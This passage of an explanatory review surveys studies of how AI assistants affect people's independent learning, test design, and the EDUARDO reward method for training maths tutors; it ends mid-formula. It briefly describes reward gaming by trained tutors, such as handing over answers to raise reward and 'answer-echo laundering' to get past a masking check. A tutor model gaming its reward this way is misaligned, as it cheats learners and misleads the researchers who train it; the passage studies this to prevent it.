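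The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their course books and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short instruction to help the pupil solve the problem. The remaining classes could use GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem.

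The first row below gives average marks out of 100 for the classes without AI, and the other rows add the estimated effect of each tool:

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, a loss of about 5 marks out of 100. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores, with a margin of error from a loss of about 3 marks to a gain of about 2. Both tools also reduced the differences between pupils' practice scores, as the copying formula would predict, but the differences returned in the exam.

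Practice scores were therefore a poor predictor of what pupils could do alone, but higher scores did not always mean less learning. Pupils with GPT Tutor had the best practice scores and did better in the exam than those with GPT Base. This counts against premise 5, because rewarding practice scores would have favoured GPT Tutor, which gave hints, over GPT Base, which gave answers.

The likely reason is that GPT Base was often wrong. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor had the correct solution and could tell pupils whether their own answers were right. If a model got almost every school problem right, copying would bring pupils close to full marks on practice problems, and hints could hardly raise their scores further. The result is consistent with limiting premise 5 to tasks the assistant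 can do reliably.

The wrong answers might also explain the exam loss, if pupils learned faulty methods from them. Bastani and colleagues think copying is the better explanation. GPT Base's reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although pupils who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. But the researchers did not test correct solutions and hints separately, so the experiment can't show how much of GPT Tutor's advantage came from withholding answers.

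Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A developer who asked users whether they had learned something would have missed the loss in learning.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a loss in independent performance after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers gave 354 adults in the United States 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

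Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group. But some of that gap arises because the researchers dropped from the analysis anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, so more weak solvers remained in the assistant group.

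Liu and colleagues point out the problem themselves, and they corrected it in a second experiment with 667 people by basing exclusions on a pretest without help. They also gave the control group a sidebar, with solutions to the pretest, and took it away before the last three problems. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6. In a third experiment, 201 people answered five reading questions with or without GPT-5 and then three more alone. These are the results for the last three problems:

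| | Solved, after AI help | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the fractions experiments, about half of the shortfall came from skipped problems and half from wrong answers, though the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before.

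People can lose persistence without losing understanding, though giving up still leaves the task unfinished. Someone who has just lost an easy source of answers, and gains nothing by being right, may not bother to try. The second experiment's control group also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so they lost less help. The researchers also tested people immediately, which leaves open whether either effect lasts until the next day.

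### Learning a library and solving puzzles

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some programmers an AI assistant while they learned to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that access to the assistant reduced their measured mastery of the library. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports that conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging suffered. Debugging is especially relevant because a person with only a recipe or a finished answer would be expected to struggle to repair something that has failed. Liu and colleagues class the experiment among those with small samples.

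Wu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, varying how many points people gave up for help. The 124 people in the analysis solved puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then had a 20-minute session, then worked alone again. During the middle session, one group had no AI. The other two could request help, giving up 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other, while a solved puzzle earned them 1 point. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, chosen at random. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right and never gave reasons.

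People who paid the lower price made an average of 6.7 requests, and those who paid the higher price made 3.3. Between the first and last sessions, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by these amounts:

| | Increase in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 |
| Help at the higher price | 1.66 |
| Help at the lower price | 1.32 |

The order is the expected one if easy answers slow learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no AI passes only a lenient test, one-sided at the 10% level, as does the difference in requests. The groups were equally accurate at the end. The clearest effect was on speed. In the last session, people who'd had cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who'd had no AI.

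### When AI help raised learning

Other experiments found that AI help improved what people could do afterwards. In 2024, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics* compared help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors and no help, with 274 people across four areas of maths. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% without help. Gains were also higher with ChatGPT's help than with the human tutors' help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

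In another experiment, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in supervised sessions, some with access to AI and some without. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI. A week later, the gain remained, and the essays they wrote alone had also improved. The essays improved more among students who had used the AI to explain concepts than among those who had used it to generate text.

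The studies probably disagree partly because their control groups had different amounts of help. The 1.85% figure was for people with no help. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the control group had textbooks, notes and a teacher's review of the topic, and in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments, people saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer. An assistant can easily help people who have nothing else to learn from. Improving on practice with good feedback is harder, and an assistant can do harm if people copy instead of practising.

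An assistant's effect on ability also depends on the task. A student who asks about an unfamiliar topic gets new information. Most adults already know how to subtract fractions, so they need practice, which the assistant lets them avoid. Some tasks lead to neither a gain nor a loss in ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people make a series of decisions. They did better while they had the AI and showed no detectable change in skill afterwards.

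### Asking for answers, hints and reasons

In the Turkish school, the assistant's design affected what pupils asked for. Pupils with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer. Those with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help with a step or tried their own answers. The researchers assigned the tools at random, so the tools caused this difference. In most other evidence on how people use help, people chose for themselves instead of being randomly assigned.

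After their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved on the post-test | Change from pretest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 |

The average loss of 6 points across everyone with access to the assistant is more trustworthy than the separate results for people who asked for answers, who lost 11 points, and people who asked for hints, who lost none. Those results may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. People who had access but didn't use the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though both groups had practised without AI. Not using an assistant can't teach anyone fractions, so most of that lead probably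 reflects differences that already existed. The pretest had only three easy problems and showed no significant difference between the groups, so it evidently failed to detect some of these differences. It may also have failed to detect differences in the people who asked for answers.

The puzzle experiment showed a similar pattern. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did. Wu and colleagues found that people who spent more of the middle session working before asking for help tended to gain more skill. They estimate that one extra minute of working alone, out of the 20, went with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of requests had no such relationship. This suggests that trying first matters more than how often people ask, but the estimate only just excludes zero, and more determined people may both try longer and improve more.

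The most detailed look at these conversations is *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), which studied people playing the end of board games. Its main study used Othello, in which two players compete to fill a board of 64 squares with discs of their own colour. In one group, 111 people played an endgame with an assistant based on GPT-5.5, which would give the best next move on request. They then played two related endgames alone. Another 100 people, recruited through the same channels, played all three alone.

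People with the assistant finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the later games, they averaged only 0.25 more discs than the comparison group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 fewer discs to 1.09 more, so the assistant made little average difference to later performance in either direction.

Among the people who had the assistant, however, those who did better with it tended to do worse later without it. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 means a perfectly reversed order and 0 means no relationship. Li and colleagues also classed players as doing well or badly, using an even board as the cutoff in the assisted game and the median as the cutoff in the later games. Of the 29 who did well with the assistant, 11 (38%) did well alone, compared with 45 (66%) of the 68 who did badly with it.

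How people talked to the assistant had opposite relationships with the two scores:

| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with assisted score | Correlation with later score |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

A player who thinks aloud might say they're leaning towards a square because it flips the most discs. The assistant can then point out that the move gives away a corner, which it couldn't do if the player had only asked where to go. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages finished the later games with 1.78 more discs than people who had never had the assistant. No other group clearly differed from the people who had never had it, not even the players who asked for moves most often. In this game, the correlation therefore seems to reflect a gain for players who reasoned aloud more than a loss for those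 who asked for moves.

One player wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times, finished the conversation in 68 seconds and narrowly won with the assistant's help, but averaged only 24 discs when playing alone. Another asked about general strategy, such as whether to prefer edges to the middle, and lost badly with 19 discs. That player then averaged 36 discs alone, equal to the best in the study, yet described the assistant as unhelpful. Rewarding the assistant for either task success or user approval would have favoured the first conversation.

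The assistant's replies followed the same pattern. Players did better later if the assistant had described the board more often, and worse if it had named the best move more often. These correlations were weak (+0.23 and −0.24), and Li and colleagues present them as exploratory. Describing the board also doesn't explain why a move is good. The assistant came closer to doing that when it said that a corner is almost always worth taking because the opponent can never flip it back.

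Li and colleagues rewrote players' messages and gave them to the assistant again to test whether phrasing changes the help players get. It does: the assistant was more likely to give the next move when a message was rewritten to request it. This doesn't show that thinking aloud improves learning, because players weren't assigned to do it, and thoughtful players may both reason aloud and learn more. The researchers found no relationship between thinking aloud and three measures of skill from before the help began, but they add that these measures barely predicted later play even in people without AI.

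The −0.31 correlation also comes from comparing people who used the same assistant, whereas training chooses between different ways of assisting. Weaker players could produce a negative correlation just by asking for more moves, as in the copying formula, even if no reply affected anyone's learning. And in the Turkish school, students using the assistant with the higher practice scores also did better on the exam. The correlation is good evidence that success with an assistant can be a misleading measure of a person's ability, but it doesn't show that raising assisted success lowers ability.

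### Ten years of a maths platform

Few of these experiments lasted more than about an hour. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for longer-term changes in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning maths. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, where students have to manipulate a plot on the screen.

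In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change in Grade 5 (about age ten). College students' times showed no such fall in supervised placement tests, so they probably had not simply become faster at word problems.

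The researchers then examined 6,698 answers to questions the platform had assigned at random in supervised placement tests. Over the same period, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 60% of word problems right, for example, that would mean a drop to about 53%. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85%.

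Rismanchian and colleagues say they can find no explanation except AI use that fits the whole pattern. But the rise and the fall could have separate causes. Students may well use AI in unsupervised tests, while something else, such as weaker reading, makes word problems harder under supervision. The records don't show who used AI. The study times and the test answers also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who later did badly. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

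*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that reaches a similar conclusion from 30 months of data on 26,811 secondary students in China. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. This evidence is closer to the individual student than the ALEKS data, but the students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the estimates depend on assumptions about how adopters would have scored without it.

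### What the argument can take from these studies

The experiments are good evidence for one part of the argument, that a developer can't use success with the assistant as a measure of transferable understanding. The Turkish school experiment and the second fractions experiment also give randomised evidence that easy access to answers can lower people's performance when they work alone.

These studies provide much less evidence about recipes. Most of them compare people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't, and those with the assistant could use it however they liked. They therefore don't cleanly test premise 4, which requires comparing steps given with reasons to steps given without them. The comparison of GPT Base with GPT Tutor comes closer, but it contrasted answers with hints, and the hints came with better information. The post-tests also used problems similar to the practice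 problems, so they measured near transfer at most.

A few experiments did vary the content of the help. Wu and colleagues cite work on chess by Poulidis and colleagues (2025), who found that the effects of AI assistance depend on whether it tells players what to do or directs their attention. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people had to recommend exercises. People who got AI explanations comparing one option with another did better on their own immediately afterwards than people whose explanations covered only the AI's choice. This suggests that the kind of explanation matters, but both groups got explanations, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a bare list of steps.

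The loss of ability from copying answers cannot be used to estimate the loss from following recipes. A person who pastes in a finished formula practises almost nothing, while a person who follows a six-click recipe at least selects the range and presses the keys, and may remember how next time. Recipes should therefore do less harm than answers, at least when the next task reuses the same steps.

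## Measuring whether a user has understood

To find out whether an assistant gives its users transferable understanding, researchers need a test that nobody can pass with a recipe alone. Most of the experiments on AI users had only some parts of such a test, which is partly why their results are hard to compare.

### Building the test

Testing people before they get help keeps the researcher from crediting the assistant with what they already knew. The later test needs different formulas because people remember answers, but scores might then rise only because the new formulas are easier. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Christoph Trattner recommends writing matched sets of items and rotating them, so that each set comes first for some people and last for others.

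Before the final test, the researcher removes the assistant and everything it wrote, including the corrected formula in the user's own sheet. Otherwise users could copy `$E$2:$G$50` from the screen, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that they understood it. The researcher also has to specify what users may keep, since working with web search requires different abilities from working with only a pencil.

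The final test starts with the task people had help with. They can pass this item with just a recipe, so it mainly helps the researcher interpret failures on the harder items. Without it, the researcher might conclude that someone's knowledge didn't transfer when they had forgotten the steps.

The user next tries a near variant of the task, which changes something the steps depend on. This helps avoid mistaking a good memory for understanding. In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz (1999) point out that different ways of learning can look equivalent on memory tests but quite different on transfer tests.

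Someone might still pass a near variant by following a slightly longer recipe. A far item shares only the principle with the original task, so including one helps keep researchers from crediting general understanding to someone who can handle only one kind of formula. *Learning and Transfer*, a teaching guide from California State University, Northridge, gives the biology example of asking students whether an artificial artery would have to be elastic, and why. Students who have only memorised facts about arteries have little to base an answer on.

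Delaying the test rules out the possibility that people succeed only because the help is fresh in their minds. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, and adding later tests if the researcher wants to make claims about how people perform months later.

The last requirement is a control group that practises for the same time without the assistant. People improve with practice, and researchers can easily credit that improvement to the assistant. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the 75 people who never used the AI went from 2.03 correct objects per minute in the first session to 3.86 in the last. If everyone had used the AI and improved that much, a researcher could have concluded that the AI nearly doubled their skill.

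### Four items for the spreadsheet user

Suppose the assistant gave the clicks that repair the price column: select the table's range, press F4 and drag the formula down. A week later, the user gets these four tasks on paper:

| Task | Answer from a memorised fix | Answer from a grasp of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same task: repair the original price column | `=VLOOKUP(A2,$E$2:$G$50,3,FALSE)`, which works | The same formula |
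| Near variant: `=SUM(B2:B2)` in C2 should give a running total of column B when copied down | `=SUM($B$2:$B$2)`, which repeats the first amount in every row | `=SUM(B$2:B2)` |
| Fix does not apply: the dollar signs are in place, but one row shows #N/A because the supplier spells that product differently | Changes the dollar signs, which can't correct a spelling | Leaves the formula alone and corrects the name |
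| Far item: the numbers 1 to 9 run down column A from A2 and along row 1 from B1, and one formula in B2 has to fill the whole multiplication table | `=$A$2*$B$1`, which puts 1 in every cell | `=$A2*B$1` |

The running total is close to the original task because it also has one range and the user copies the formula down one column. But only the start of the range should stay fixed, so locking the whole range fails. The multiplication table has no range, lookup or error message to prompt the user to think of dollar signs.

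The test paper should remind users where a dollar sign can go and what it does to the letter or number after it, so that nobody fails for forgetting the notation. They still have to work out which references should move. Testing on paper also limits trial and error. The multiplication formula has two references, each with four possible arrangements of dollar signs, so someone at a computer could try the 16 versions until the table looked right.

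A user who passes the first task and fails the other three has probably learned only the recipe. But anyone can get a single item wrong by mistake, so a real test would need several of each kind. The items also have to be new to the user. If the assistant had mentioned that a multiplication table needs `=$A2*B$1`, the far item would test memory too.

The wrong formulas in the table would make good options in a multiple-choice version. Concept inventories, which test basic ideas in a science, use common misconceptions as wrong options. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, note that students who treat science as mainly memorising definitions and formulas are unlikely to do well on most of these tests.

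### Normalised gain

Researchers often combine the scores before and after teaching into one number, the normalised gain:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

If users solve 25% of the items before the help and 55% afterwards, they have gained 30 of a possible 75 points, so $g$ is 0.40. *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) used $g$ to compare 62 physics courses, which had 6,542 students in total. The measure seemed to allow a fair comparison between classes that started at very different levels.

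$g$ may not be so fair. A group that goes from 65% to 95% also gains 30 points, but its $g$ is 0.86. Nissen and colleagues analysed scores from 4,551 students and concluded that the measure favours groups with high starting scores. Coletta and Steinert (2020) reply that the apparent bias comes from leaving students' abilities out of the analysis, but they also think ability may affect $g$ more than teaching does. Either way, a higher $g$ is weak evidence of better help unless the groups started out similar.

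The measure also works poorly when some users' scores fall. Suppose one user goes from 20% to 60%, a $g$ of 0.5, while another drops from 90% to 80%, a $g$ of −1. The average of the two gains is −0.25. But if the researcher averages the scores first, the average rises from 55% to 70%, and $g$ is +0.33. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, report that researchers use both methods and often don't state which. For a user who starts at 100%, the formula divides by zero.

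Dropouts can also inflate the result of a delayed test. If those who learned least don't come back, the average rises although nobody has learned more. Dropouts also distort Cohen's $d$, a common alternative that divides the gain by the spread of scores. If the researcher has assigned people to groups at random, a gain score is less necessary, and comparing the groups' final scores, adjusted for the baseline, is usually enough.

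### How carry-over hides learning

A researcher could save on participants by having each person try every kind of help. Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, did this with 12 people, using three simple food and drink recipes and the application of a tourniquet. Each participant did the same task three times: once with only a brief statement of the goal, once with written steps, and once with an AI agent that guided them through a headset. The order varied. These are the success rates, according to what the person had done before:

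| Guidance on this attempt | First attempt | After no guidance | After written steps | After the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – | 50% | 67% |
| Written steps | 29% | 60% | – | 75% |
| AI agent | 70% | 100% | 80% | – |

A simple average of each row gives 46% for no guidance and 83% for the AI agent. But on a first attempt, people without guidance succeeded only 20% of the time. The 46% is higher because it includes people who had already used the agent or the written steps, so anything they learned from the agent raises the average for no guidance.

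Bellos and colleagues avoided this mistake by separating the attempts, and they suggest that the agent is an effective training tool. They also acknowledge that repetition alone could improve performance, and their figures support this. Success with written steps was 29% on a first attempt and 60% after an attempt without guidance, even though nobody had taught the participants anything. Measuring how much participants learned from the agent would have required a comparison group that did the task twice without guidance. The samples were also small, and every repeat used the same task, so even a clear improvement could have come from remembering the steps.

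### A protocol for fact-checking tools

Trattner's protocol, published in September 2026, avoids most of these problems. It is for AI tools that help people judge whether claims are true. After a baseline test, the researcher randomly assigns each person to one of four activities:

- Answer-first practice, where the AI gives its verdict and explanation before the person makes a judgement.
- Evidence-first practice, where the person sees the evidence and has to make a judgement before the AI gives the same verdict and explanation.
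- Active practice on similar claims without AI, using the same sources.
- An unrelated activity that takes the same amount of time.

Right after practice, people in the two AI groups judge new claims, with access to the assistant randomised for each claim. A week or two later, everyone judges more new claims without the assistant. Some resemble the practice claims, some come from the same subject but need a different kind of evidence, and some need the same strategy in a different subject.

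The design gives two measures. The epistemic transfer effect is the difference between two groups' scores on the delayed test. The tool-removal cost is the difference between scores with and without the assistant straight after practice. Despite its name, the tool-removal cost shows only how much the assistant adds at that moment, not that anyone has lost a skill.

In Trattner's invented example, people score 70% on the delayed test after practising with AI, 70% after active practice and 60% after an unrelated activity. Having the assistant adds 20 points straight after practice. The transfer effect is 10 points compared with the unrelated activity and zero compared with active practice. So people learned from practising with the AI, but no more than they would have learned without it. A study would need both control groups to show this.

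The protocol is also meant to prevent researchers from treating an unclear result as proof of no difference. The researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example anything under five points, and claims that two groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them falls within that range.

Trattner describes an earlier study that assigned 552 adults to answer-first, evidence-first or source-based practice, of whom 474 returned after about eight days. The odds of a correct judgement were 21% lower in the evidence-first group than in the answer-first group, but the confidence interval ran from 38% lower to slightly higher, so the researchers could claim neither a difference nor equivalence. The study had no group without practice. Everyone in the AI groups had the assistant for the first four items of the immediate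 test but not for the last four, so tiredness may explain part of the drop in their scores.

The same design could test whether recipes fail when the task changes. Instead of the two kinds of AI practice, one group would get recipes and the other would get the same steps with the reasons for them. The delayed test would then allow a direct comparison of the two groups.

### Readiness to learn

Bransford and Schwartz think unaided tests miss much of what people gain from learning. They call such tests "sequestered problem solving", by analogy with juries that courts isolate from outside information. Test-takers can't look anything up, ask a colleague, or try an idea and revise it. So the tests show whether people can directly apply what they know, but not whether it has prepared them to learn new things.

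In one study, fifth-graders and college students wrote plans to save bald eagles from extinction. Neither group's plans were close to adequate. But when asked what they wanted to research, the fifth-graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as their size and diet, while the college students asked about ecosystems and predators. The college students seemed better prepared to learn how to write a good plan, although their plans didn't show it.

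A second experiment measured what students learned. Some college students looked for patterns in simplified data from memory experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter on the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture and predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had worked with the data did much better. A third group worked with the data twice and heard no lecture, and its predictions were very poor. If the study had not included a lecture, a researcher would have concluded that working with the data was nearly useless.

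A spreadsheet user could similarly know that references shift when they copy a formula, but have only ever seen dollar signs in front of both the letter and the number. They may fail the multiplication table without the reminder on the paper, but might solve it in a minute with a short help page about locking only the letter or only the number. A user who knows only the clicks may not see how the page applies. A researcher could give the page to a randomly chosen half of each group and see which group benefits more. Bransford and Schwartz were building something similar for geometry, in which people could choose help ranging from a dictionary of terms to a simulation, and should need less of it over time.

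This is a good reason to give people a chance to learn during the test, but not to drop unaided items. The lecture experiment also ended with an unaided test. Bransford and Schwartz also value such tests for revealing which situations a person recognises as similar, as the multiplication table does.

### Testing with the assistant still there

Another objection is that users will still have the assistant next month, so perhaps the fair test is how well they solve new problems with it. Trattner accepts part of this, noting that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. He thinks people's later ability to work unaided matters most when they are likely to face similar situations without equivalent help and mistakes would be serious.

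Almost everyone can get a high assisted score by copying the assistant's answers, so the new problems have to require something from the user, such as noticing that the supplier's extra column has filled the price column with stock figures. The assistant could fix this at once, but only if the user asks. The researcher could also have the assistant occasionally give a wrong formula, in a setting where it does no harm, and count how many people catch it.

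A test like this is fair to someone who will always have an assistant, and understanding still helps them pass it. But it can't show what happens when the assistant is unavailable, so the researcher needs the unaided test as well.

### What a reliable comparison costs

Suppose 50% of people who get a recipe pass the far item, compared with 60% of those who get an explanation. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

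$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 388. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 in each group.

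If only 80% of people return for the delayed test, the researcher has to recruit 482 per group, or 964 in total. Wu and colleagues paid each participant $9 for about an hour, and at that rate one comparison would cost nearly $8,700. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues spent about $400 on a whole training run with a simulated student. Testing each person on several items and adjusting for the baseline would reduce the number of people needed, but the difference in cost would remain large.

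Training can average over thousands of noisy scores, so it doesn't need a reliable judgement on every pair of replies. But it does need the scores quickly. If every score arrives a week after the conversation, twenty rounds of training take about five months, whereas Cursor completes a round in about five hours.

People also can't be reset to the same starting point, as a simulated student is before each of its eight dialogues. A person who has just had dollar signs explained can't go back to not knowing about them, so eight dialogues need eight people. Those people will differ in what they already know, which adds noise to the comparison between replies.

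### Why asking users is not enough

Asking people whether they have understood is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. Bransford and Schwartz asked people which of several pizzas were the best and worst value for money. Most middle school students got it wrong because they went by the biggest and smallest numbers, and many were so confident that they saw no need to learn more.

People don't always misjudge their understanding in the same direction, so correcting for overconfidence wouldn't solve this. Teaching that demands more activity from students can make them feel they are learning less. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning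 in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more in the active sessions.

Satisfaction is an even less direct measure of understanding. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop. Students in the more active version had greater knowledge and confidence, but they were no more satisfied and rated the workshop no higher. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction could therefore get the same reward for teaching users less.

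Self-reports are more useful when the researcher can check them. Before seeing the result, a user can state the probability $p$ that their formula is right. The researcher scores this as $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A user who is 90% sure of the wrong formula `=$A$2*$B$1` scores 0.81, and one who is 30% sure of it scores 0.09. Both fail the item, but the second is more likely to check the table before relying on it.

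## Rewarding success on a new problem without the assistant's words

Testing people on a changed task without the assistant is slow and expensive, but a simulated student can take such a test after every training dialogue, and the result can serve as the reward. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan trained maths tutors this way with a method called EDUARDO, the most direct remedy so far for a reward that favours handing over answers.

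The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained earned its reward when the student solved the same problem again with the tutor's words in view. Giving away the answer raised that reward, so the researchers had to add a penalty and find a suitable size for it. EDUARDO changes the test instead, and it has three conditions:

- The student takes the test on a new version of the problem, which never comes up in the dialogue.
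- During the test, the student sees its own messages but none of the tutor's.
- A dialogue fails if the tutor said something false or handed over the solution.

### A new problem with the same method

The researchers took 10,000 maths problems for training and 500 for testing, and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite each one with different numbers or a different story while keeping the method of solution the same. Gemini then solved each new problem in a fresh conversation, and the researchers kept the problem only if this answer matched the one Gemini had given when writing it.

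In one original problem, $m$ is a root of $x^2 - 2x - 7 = 0$ and the task is to find $m^2 - 2m + 1$. Since $m^2 - 2m = 7$, the answer is 8. In the new version, $r$ is a root of $x^2 - 5x - 4 = 0$ and the task is to find $r^2 - 5r + 10$, which is 14.

Remembering the 8 doesn't help with the new version. But a student could get both problems right with a recipe, by taking the last number in the equation, flipping its sign, and adding the last number in the question. A student who knew only this recipe would fail if the new version asked for the value of $2m^2 - 4m$ given the first equation, because the recipe gives 7 and the correct answer is 14. The researchers' rewrites preserve the method, so they avoid changes like that. The test can therefore distinguish students who have a method from students who have only an answer, but it can't show whether students understand the method or follow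 it by rote. EDUARDO addresses premise 5, about handing over answers, much more directly than it does the premises about recipes.

The new problems also had to be about as hard as the originals. The student model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tried each problem 16 times before any tutoring. The researchers rejected a new version if the student solved it more than 75% of the time, or if its solve rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. The final collection has 8,671 pairs, 8,238 for training and 433 for testing. In the training pairs, the student solved 28.9% of the originals and 28.0% of the new versions on average.

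### Hiding the tutor's words

The student model is frozen, so training never changes it. Its instructions don't tell it to act confused, so its mistakes are real. The tutor can send up to 11 messages. It isn't given the solution and has to work out the problem itself.

When the dialogue ends, a program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)". The student model then receives this transcript and the new problem, and writes 16 solutions. The dialogue can therefore help only through what the student wrote.

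Suppose the same program ran on a conversation about the broken price column. If the assistant listed the clicks and the user replied "ok, done", the program would leave nothing useful in the transcript. If the user had instead written "the table has to stay put, but A2 has to move", the program would keep that sentence, which could help with the next formula.

A tutor could still get around the mask by having the student repeat the tutor's words. The researchers saw this during development, in a trick they named answer-echo laundering. A repeated method would still help the student on the new problem, although a repeated answer would not.

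Masking also removes more than a person would forget. People remember some of what they read, and Kieras and Bovair's participants operated the control panel better after reading about its accumulators. Macina, Kapur and Sachan justify the mask with research showing that people retain far less of what they read passively than of what they produce themselves. But the mask removes everything the tutor wrote, so an explanation earns reward only if it changes what the student writes.

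### Two gates

A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the dialogue as the student saw it, together with the correct answer. It answers each of two yes-or-no questions three times, and the majority answer to each is used.

The handover gate fails a dialogue if the tutor states the answer before the student has written it, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves the student only the arithmetic. The tutor may name the method after an attempt, or demonstrate it on a different example. The judge must quote the message at fault to fail a dialogue.

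The correctness gate fails false statements, including telling the student that a correct step is wrong, and dialogues that end with a student's mistake uncorrected. The researchers added rules against other ways of gaming the reward, such as asking the student to repeat the tutor's words or never engaging with the problem.

### The reward for one dialogue

Let $p_{\text{pre}}$ be the share of the student's 16 solutions to the new problem that were right before tutoring, and $p_{\text{post}}$ the share that were right afterwards. The learning gain is:

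$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}} \\[2ex] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the normalised gain. The second avoids the very large negative values that normalised gain produces when a student starts near full marks and gets worse. The reward is then:

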